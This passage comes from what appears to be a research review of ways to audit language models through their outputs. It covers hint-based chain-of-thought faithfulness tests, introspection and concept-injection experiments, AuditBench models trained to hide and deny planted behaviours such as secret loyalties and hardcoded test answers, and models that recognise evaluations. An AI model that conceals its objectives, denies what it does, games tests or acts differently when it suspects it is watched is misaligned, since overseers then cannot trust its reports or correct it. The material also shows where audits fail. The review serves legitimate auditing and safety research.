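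*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues had used in 2025. In the earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The rates for Young's models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Written reasoning seems to help, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

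These rates come from the models' raw reasoning, which many companies hide. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
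| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who saw only the answers would have found mention of the hint in a third of the cases. In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in none of the 819 answers but in the reasoning 93% of the time. The keyword search counted any use of a word such as "professor" or "pattern", so some of these mentions may not be admissions that the hint mattered.

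Anthropic's reports on recent models had described hint tests as no longer informative, because the models seldom followed hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from a project at Redwood Research, reports that in a new test of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, all of them still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. But for these models and the newest Claude and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of hints.

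The choice of judge also affected the result. Claude 3 Opus counted far fewer acknowledgements of hints in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. A difference between the 25% from 2025 and a newer model's score could therefore reflect a change of judge as much as a change in the models. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, which the Redwood project could not explain.

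Correct hints cause a further problem because the model might have reached the right answer without them. All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly when asked again without the hint. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by using wrong hints.

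Results also depend on where the model finds the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and asked questions on which the models had taken no firm position without it. The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking for a mention. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ the share of those in which the reasoning records the decision, the share of silently tailored answers is

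$$U = F(1 - V).$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning includes an acknowledgment of this in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers follow the preference without acknowledgment. For every model, acknowledgments were less common when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A model that does well when hints are in the user's message may therefore do much worse as an agent that reads files and email.

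Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cause without being false. A few sentences can't describe everything in a computation, so a missing hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. To test this, they sampled up to 128 explanations per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ explanations that lead to the hinted answer mention it, that chance is

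$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For one Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 explanations. More samples hardly helped for hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares.

At least one of 16 explanations may be likely to mention the hint even if each one rarely does. If only one explanation in ten mentions it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 0.81. A user who reads a single explanation would usually not learn about the hint. The objection does show that an auditor shouldn't call an explanation false just because it omits the hint. In many of the cases that failed the hint test, replacing the written reasoning with three dots changed the answer, so the reasoning had influenced the original answer.

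Passing the test is also limited evidence of introspection. The hint is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the prompt and sees the model choose B could guess that the hint influenced the answer. A better test would influence the model's answer in a way that the text doesn't reveal.

### Preferences installed by fine-tuning

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used fine-tuning to give GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 buyers, each choosing one kind of product, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each option had five attributes $o_i$, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each buyer had five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The buyer chose the option with the higher total

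$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i.$$

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each buyer but never showed them the attribute weights behind those choices. The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
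|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and reports by the original model, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. They were a rough guide to what mattered in the models' choices. General knowledge can't explain their accuracy, since a random buyer was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the buyers and tested them on the other half. That training also improved reports about preferences the models had before any fine-tuning.

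A text-only auditor could run part of this test on an ordinary model by collecting its choices, estimating the weights and comparing them with what the model says. But a model might favour natural light in its choices, and say that it does, just because most people like light. Only the random weights rule this out, and installing them requires fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a description of Macbeth, which they could recall without examining how they decide.

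In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to choose as intended, with correlations of about 0.9 between intended weights and choices, but only the largest came to report its new preferences accurately, and it did so late in training. At an early checkpoint, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with its reports. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between choices and reports, so the preferences they reported tended to be the opposite of those their choices showed.

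Good decisions therefore don't guarantee good self-reports, even on the same subject. An auditor with text can tell the early checkpoint from the late one by comparing reports with choices. Atkinson and colleagues wanted a method that would also work where no such comparison is possible. They measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to deciding and to reporting, then compared the two patterns in 32 pairs of models. The average similarity was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones.

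This suggests that accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as choices did. In another experiment, the researchers trained only the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, and its reports became much better. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the later layers, which put things into words, to use it. The method requires access to weights and gradients, and the researchers tried it only on this narrow task.

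### Injected concepts

Lindsey changed a model's activations directly and left the text alone. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations $a_c$ after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average $\bar a$ for other words. He then added the difference to the activations $h$ at one layer while the model answered a question:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(a_c - \bar a)$$

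The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" could have noticed the odd word in its own text.

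At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not have got the answer from the prompt.

Most trials failed, and some failures show that a model can deny detecting a concept that is affecting its reply. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Results were much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Only two of 50 replies then suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

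An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model didn't say yes more often. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with questions closer to the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so its yes answers at those layers weren't evidence of introspection.

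At one of the better layers, Qwen still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the bias explains only part of the effect at these layers. An auditor who used only unrelated questions as a control would have missed the bias.

Lederman and Mahowald also checked whether the models could name the injected concept. With 821 concepts, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama's highest figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

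Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should be related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Most of the mistakes were common, concrete words. When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, the models named the concept correctly much more often but detected the injection only slightly more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can notice that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then make up the content. A confident, detailed self-report may therefore be accurate only in saying that something happened.

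### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the test must be impossible to pass using the input alone. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

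The second condition excludes many uses of internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but people don't usually call that introspection. Similarly, a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. It might detect every injection without representing its own states in Singh and colleagues' sense.

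Singh and colleagues first re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels computed from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had shown models sentences about everyday moral conduct, each with such a label, and found that the models could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers only on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better.

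The same happened in a test of how a model handles a conflict between a fact it knows and a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome." The labels described how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own two sets of labels with 48% and 42% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" reached 57% and 50%.

Singh and colleagues also gave the models labels based on an arbitrary pattern in their activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always choosing the more common label. The models' earlier success could therefore have come from the meaning of the sentences. This doesn't prove that the models lack access to their activations, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from examples.

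Aoki and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments on whether models can control their activations. A model that has to raise a morality score and may write anything can do so by writing a kind sentence. They made four open models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and gave them only a score from 0 to 100, computed from their activations. To raise it, a model would have to change its activations without changing its words. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and differed between models and types of sentence.

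Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design. But in Lindsey's experiment, injections were the only unusual events, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without an injection, in which a misleading prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

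Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed a version of Lindsey's original test, with few false alarms on normal trials. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", they often labelled misleading prompts as injections. They still couldn't tell misleading prompts from injections when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama was close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues report this kind of confusion in four open models, but they could not test the Claude models Lindsey used because outsiders can't inject anything into those.

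### What happens inside the model

Some researchers reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is already introspection. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses Lindsey's criteria, which concern what a report depends on. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection by function in this way, but they object to the stronger reading that a phrase such as "introspective awareness" invites.

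The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as introspection. But the confusion between tampering and misleading prompts matters to an auditor under either definition, because a model that reports tampering whenever its input is strange would be poor at detecting it.

Zou and colleagues also designed a harder task. A model saw ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers read only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

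| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

A random choice among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. A tendency to answer yes couldn't produce these results, because the model had to identify the location of the change. However, the labels made a surprising difference. When the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

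The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from other runs. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it named. When the two groups received outputs from runs with injections at different words, the model usually named the word from the run that supplied the later heads' outputs.

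Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, had earlier found a similar division in Gemma 3 27B. In their account, one set of internal features makes the model answer "no" by default. Injections activate other features, which vary by concept and suppress the first set. The effect can't be reduced to a single direction in the activations that favours "yes". The model names the concept using mostly separate parts of the network, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying it.

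The ability to detect injections came from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose training stages are public, the ability appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Fine-tuning on good replies alone didn't produce it.

Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The original model would often have answered "no" because it had learned to deny detection, even though the signal was present.

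These experiments show that the reports depend on internal changes through an identifiable route. Singh and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards the evidence they want. But a general anomaly detector would also need a circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance, so it remains open whether the reports involve second-order computation.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to locate an injection. As OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, they altered its activations for one of them, then compared the model's answer with that of a linear probe on its activations. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

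| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, where it reached 37%. The injection was four times the typical size of the activations, and an injection that strong leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens whether or not the network has learned anything. Success at this task may only require a model to detect a trace that is easy to read, and it gives little evidence about whether the model could explain its reasoning.

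The choice of layer also mattered, since accuracy in the finished base model fell to 38% when the researchers injected at a slightly later layer. The base model located injections without any post-training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that base models couldn't detect whether an injection had occurred. Rubin and colleagues note that these are different tasks, so the results don't conflict.

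### States that models don't report

The gap between the probe and the model at the early stage suggests that a model may have an internal state it doesn't report. Lederman and Mahowald found another example in trials where their models denied an injection. They converted the activations at each layer into provisional token probabilities. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. It fell again before the final layer, so an auditor who read only the reply would have seen an ordinary "no".

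*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar result from injecting activation patterns associated with pain. The injected state changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, asking about it produced almost no reports beyond those in matched controls. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. Whether the state resembles pain in any other respect is a separate question, but a text-only auditor who asked this model about it would have concluded that it was absent.

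### Why text refutes more easily than it establishes

For a model with fixed weights $W$, the text $x$ determines the activations $h$. Suppose the model's report follows some rule $f$ that uses both the text and the activations. Then

$$h = g_W(x), \qquad f(x, h) = f\bigl(x, g_W(x)\bigr),$$

so the report is also a function of the text. Some other rule could give the same reply to every prompt by a route that never uses the state in question, and collecting more replies wouldn't tell the two rules apart.

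*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Rubin et al., 2026) found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it. Training on cases where researchers had changed the signal itself reduced this reliance. An injection similarly distinguishes reports based on the internal state $h$ from reports based on the text $x$. It changes $h$ to $g_W(x) + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the injected pattern, but leaves $x$ as it was, so the text can't explain a change in the report.

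The best an auditor can do with text alone is compare the model's accuracy about itself with that of outsiders. But outsiders who do worse than the model may just be poor guessers, and a better one could remove the model's advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models can solve standard tests of describing another model's activations in words without any access to those activations, so an apparent advantage should be tested against a strong outsider.

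An auditor needs only a clear failure to refute a claim. If a model claims that it can sense its temperature but its reports stay the same across the whole range, the claim is false for that model and prompt. If a model claims that it chose B on the evidence alone but reliably chooses B only when a professor recommends it, that claim is also false.

In each of these refutations, the auditor knew something about the cause independently of the model's report, having set the temperature or planted the hint. The auditor has no such independent knowledge when a model reports unease. If a model reports unease about a question, and the report disappears after the auditor rewords the question, the rewording may have changed only the report. It may also have changed the model's internal state, since new text produces new activations. The replies would look the same in both cases.

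## Can questioning alone uncover behaviour a model was trained to deny?

A model's denial that it has a secret loyalty reads the same whether the model has no such loyalty, has one but lacks any information about it that it can put into words, or has that information but has learned to deny the loyalty.

How much a denial is worth depends on how often a model with the behaviour would make it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour $H$. By Bayes' rule, a denial $D$ changes the odds as follows:

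$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\neg H \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a certain behaviour. Suppose also that models without the behaviour deny it 99% of the time. If models with the behaviour would deny it only 30% of the time, a denial lowers the probability to about 3%. If training has raised that 30% to 95%, a denial lowers the probability only to 9.6%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

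### Not knowing and not saying

When a model falsely denies a behaviour, a different question may bring out the information if the model has it. If it doesn't, more questions about the behaviour won't help, and the auditor has to create situations in which the behaviour might appear.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use a working definition from Casademunt and colleagues: a model knows a hidden fact if it reports the fact under some conditions, even though it censors it most of the time. An auditor who has only text can use this definition to show that a model knows something, but not that it doesn't. A specific, correct admission that similar models don't make shows that the model had the information, but a model that admits nothing after a thousand questions may be either ignorant or thoroughly trained to deny the fact.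 Blandfort and Pawar faced the same difficulty when their indirect questions got no better answers than direct ones.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

To test how well audits work, researchers need to know what a model is hiding, so they train the hidden behaviour into it themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate.

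*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only an API. This suggests that the extra access helped, but one team's failure is weak evidence about what text can reveal. The result also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

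Shenoy and colleagues put 100 general questions to an open replica of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and its answers disclosed only two of its 52 planted behaviours.

Access to more than a model's text doesn't guarantee success either. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten detection methods reliably identified these models, including methods that used the models' activations or further training.

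### How AuditBench's models learned to deny

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B a fictional identity, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. Other versions flatter every user, invent citations about AI safety, or withhold information from users who might harm animals.

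The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated questioner drew confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote those replies so that they revealed nothing. The researchers trained half of the models only on the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the denial gave 56 models.

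Before this last step, all the models trained on documents confessed frequently, but most of those trained on conversations did not confess reliably. The second group had only practised the behaviour, whereas the first had read thousands of descriptions of it, so the second group may have been unable to describe it rather than unwilling to. Some of them did confess when the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply, so at least those models had some of the information. Betley and colleagues' models also described habits they had learned only from examples.

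Denial training then made confessions much rarer. KTO reduced them more than SFT did, and the models trained on documents still confessed more often than the others.

### Thirteen sets of tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each test model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The researchers did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

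In the simplest set-up, the agent could only chat with the model and write its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the other 12 set-ups, it had one extra tool. The table gives the overall success rates for eight of these.

| Set-up | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, having the model write the user's message, or having it continue plain text (three separate set-ups) | 34.5–35.0% |
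| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied reply openings | 51.6% |
| Many varied contexts for a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools have an auxiliary model write 20 or 100 different inputs at a time, then run them all and return the results. Without that help, the agent used the same techniques badly. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it wrote the start of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

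Chat alone worked best for behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging users to become attached, which the agent could spot without a confession. It also found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. But it found the tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64, compared with 41 for an agent that could read Petri's summaries. Petri holds longer conversations, which may give this tendency more chance to appear.

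Behaviours that depended on a narrow condition were harder to find. An agent that could only chat with the model had little reason to say that it worked at Anthropic, so it rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. When the test models wrote user messages themselves, some of the imagined users mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one SFT-trained model and 14 of 16 on the other. None of the tools that used activations helped the agent find this behaviour.

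### Where reading activations helped

Five of the 12 extra tools used activations. Two changed them, and the other three translated them into readable forms, such as labelled features, likely next tokens or plain-language descriptions.

How much these tools helped depended on how the model was trained. For the models trained on documents and SFT denials, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. For those trained on conversations and SFT denials, it was about 34% either way. For the KTO models, the tools lowered the average success rate by between three and four percentage points.

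Additional tools could still be decisive in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model found this in one of 16 runs. With a list of active features, some related to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent found it in eight runs, and with descriptions of the activations in words, it did so in 14. With either of two tools that generate varied prompts, it did so in 15.

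An agent can also fail to use relevant evidence that a tool produces. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the features pointed to competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for hardcoded answers.

Changing the model's activations to make it more "honest" did the most harm. The model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent pursued them. An auditor therefore has to check any admission against what the model does.

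The success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If the agent produced ten plausible suspicions about a harmless model, someone would have to investigate all ten.

### What a customer could repeat

Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three best tools as black-box because they use only text inputs and outputs. But an ordinary customer may not be able to use them. The researchers describe their chat-only set-up as similar to what most APIs offer, and the other techniques as additions to it.

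Chat services normally add the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's turn. A customer who can't control those markers can't make the model write the user's message or continue plain text with no roles. Only some commercial models allow prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all three techniques.

The most relevant figure for an auditor with text-only access is therefore 35.5%. Such an auditor might do better, because none of the 13 set-ups combined ordinary chat with a large set of varied prompts. Petri came closest, but its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with flattery or invented citations. Writing scenarios for the behaviours in question might improve the result, as might using a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5.

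### What planted behaviours can stand for

AuditBench's models could be easier or harder to audit than a frontier model with a real hidden behaviour. All the main results come from one base model, which is much weaker than the best current systems. The researchers used narrow, deliberate training to instil each behaviour, and work by Minder and colleagues suggests that such training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during a company's normal training might be more diffuse. On the other hand, a company's model may never have been trained to deny the behaviour.

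The results also varied so much with the training method that a single average can mislead. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and SFT denials, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations and KTO denials. For the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool overall was having the model continue plain text. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. It probably worked so well on the models trained on documents because they had learned their behaviour from plain text. An unwanted habit in a commercial model is more likely to come from examples or rewards than from 40,000 documents describing it, so the lower figure may be a better guide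 to how well the tool would work on commercial models.

Planted models can have accidental faults as well. Many of the original KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. The researchers traced this to errors in the training data, corrected them, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

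### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Between asking questions and reading activations there is a middle route, which is to train the model to answer questions about itself truthfully. For their introspection adapters, Shenoy and colleagues started from one base model $M$ and made hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter $A$, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in weights that planted behaviour $i$, $x$ a question and $y$ the correct description, the training minimises

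$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\oplus$ means adding weights to the model. Only $A$ changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work for every copy, it can't simply memorise one answer. In a second stage, the adapter learned to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

The researchers then attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, which it had not been trained on. An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. That lead may have shrunk, since the best tool reaches 58.0% in the current version of AuditBench, and the 59% may come from the models as they were before the correction. The replica of Marks and colleagues' model admitted 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter, up from two without it, but never stated the objective that connected them, which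 was to please reward models.

Some evidence suggests that the adapter brings out information the models already had. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, a minimal version of the adapter that changed only one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Such a small change seems unlikely to teach a model facts about its own behaviour. If it didn't, the models already had information about at least some of the behaviour they denied.

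The adapter also produces false reports. When the researchers attached it to a model without the planted behaviours, the model tended to describe behaviours from the adapter's training set. The adapter was also worse at finding behaviour that was already in the base model when the adapter's training began. In two tests, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This matters for auditing a company's main model, because an earlier version without the behaviour may not exist.

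### A test on eight other models

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five replies described the behaviour. This measure is generous because a model that described the behaviour in only 37% of its replies could score about 90%.

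| Hidden behaviour | Hit rate with introspection adapter |
|---|---|
| Inserts French phrases after a French cue | 1.00 |
| Formats replies as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| Switches to French after a code word | 0.00 |
| Rephrases replies as requests for cooperation | Near 0 |

When the adapter failed, it produced specific wrong answers rather than vague or empty ones. For the last two behaviours in the table, at least 99% of the replies described some other behaviour that the model didn't have. The two perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter works, because both behaviours were probably in its training set.

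The hit rate also depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. When the researchers planted the French phrases again with different fine-tuning settings, the rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. An auditor who received a confident report from the adapter could not tell from the report alone which of these cases applied.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts, then take the difference to get a direction that represents what the model learned. The adapter's training keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. A further condition keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English instead of, for example, replying in French.

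SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 across all eight models and was above zero on each, while the introspection adapter averaged 0.39. SAR also cut the share of replies that described a false behaviour from 59% to 29%, though human raters found a smaller reduction. Both methods often identified the behaviour but invented the condition that triggers it.

SAR uses the fine-tuning data, but its reports also depended on what the model had learned. To check whether SAR was only summarising the data, the researchers applied it to the French-switching model at five points during fine-tuning, using the same data each time. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had hardly learned the behaviour, and rose above 0.50 once it had.

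Anyone can question a model through SAR in plain text once the adapter is built, but building it requires the model's weights and fine-tuning data. An auditor who has both could also search the data directly, so SAR is most useful when a model has learned something broader than its training examples. One model, trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, described a general tendency to say untrue things.

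### When the model recognises a test

Even an audit that looks for behaviour and ignores denials relies on the model behaving in the test as it would with real users. A model that can tell tests from real conversations may not do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and asked questions such as whether each conversation was an evaluation. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

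The method needs only text, but its scores depend on the questions and conversations used. A set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, and conversations written by Claude looked more like real use to every model than those written by GPT or Gemini. The researchers also acknowledge that the method makes a circular assumption, which is that models answer honestly when asked whether they think they are being tested.

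An auditor can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on six open models. The probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. Prompts the probes scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such a sign, with correlations below 0.19. The probes may partly respond to differences in topic and style, but a model's silence is still poor evidence that it took a test for real use.

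Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing in commercial models. In June 2026, Anthropic described it as significant in Claude Mythos 5 and "not always verbalized". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used interpretability tools to look for it in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, they found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic didn't report whether the choices became better or worse. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

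### What recognition does to a test result

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are being tested, and evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

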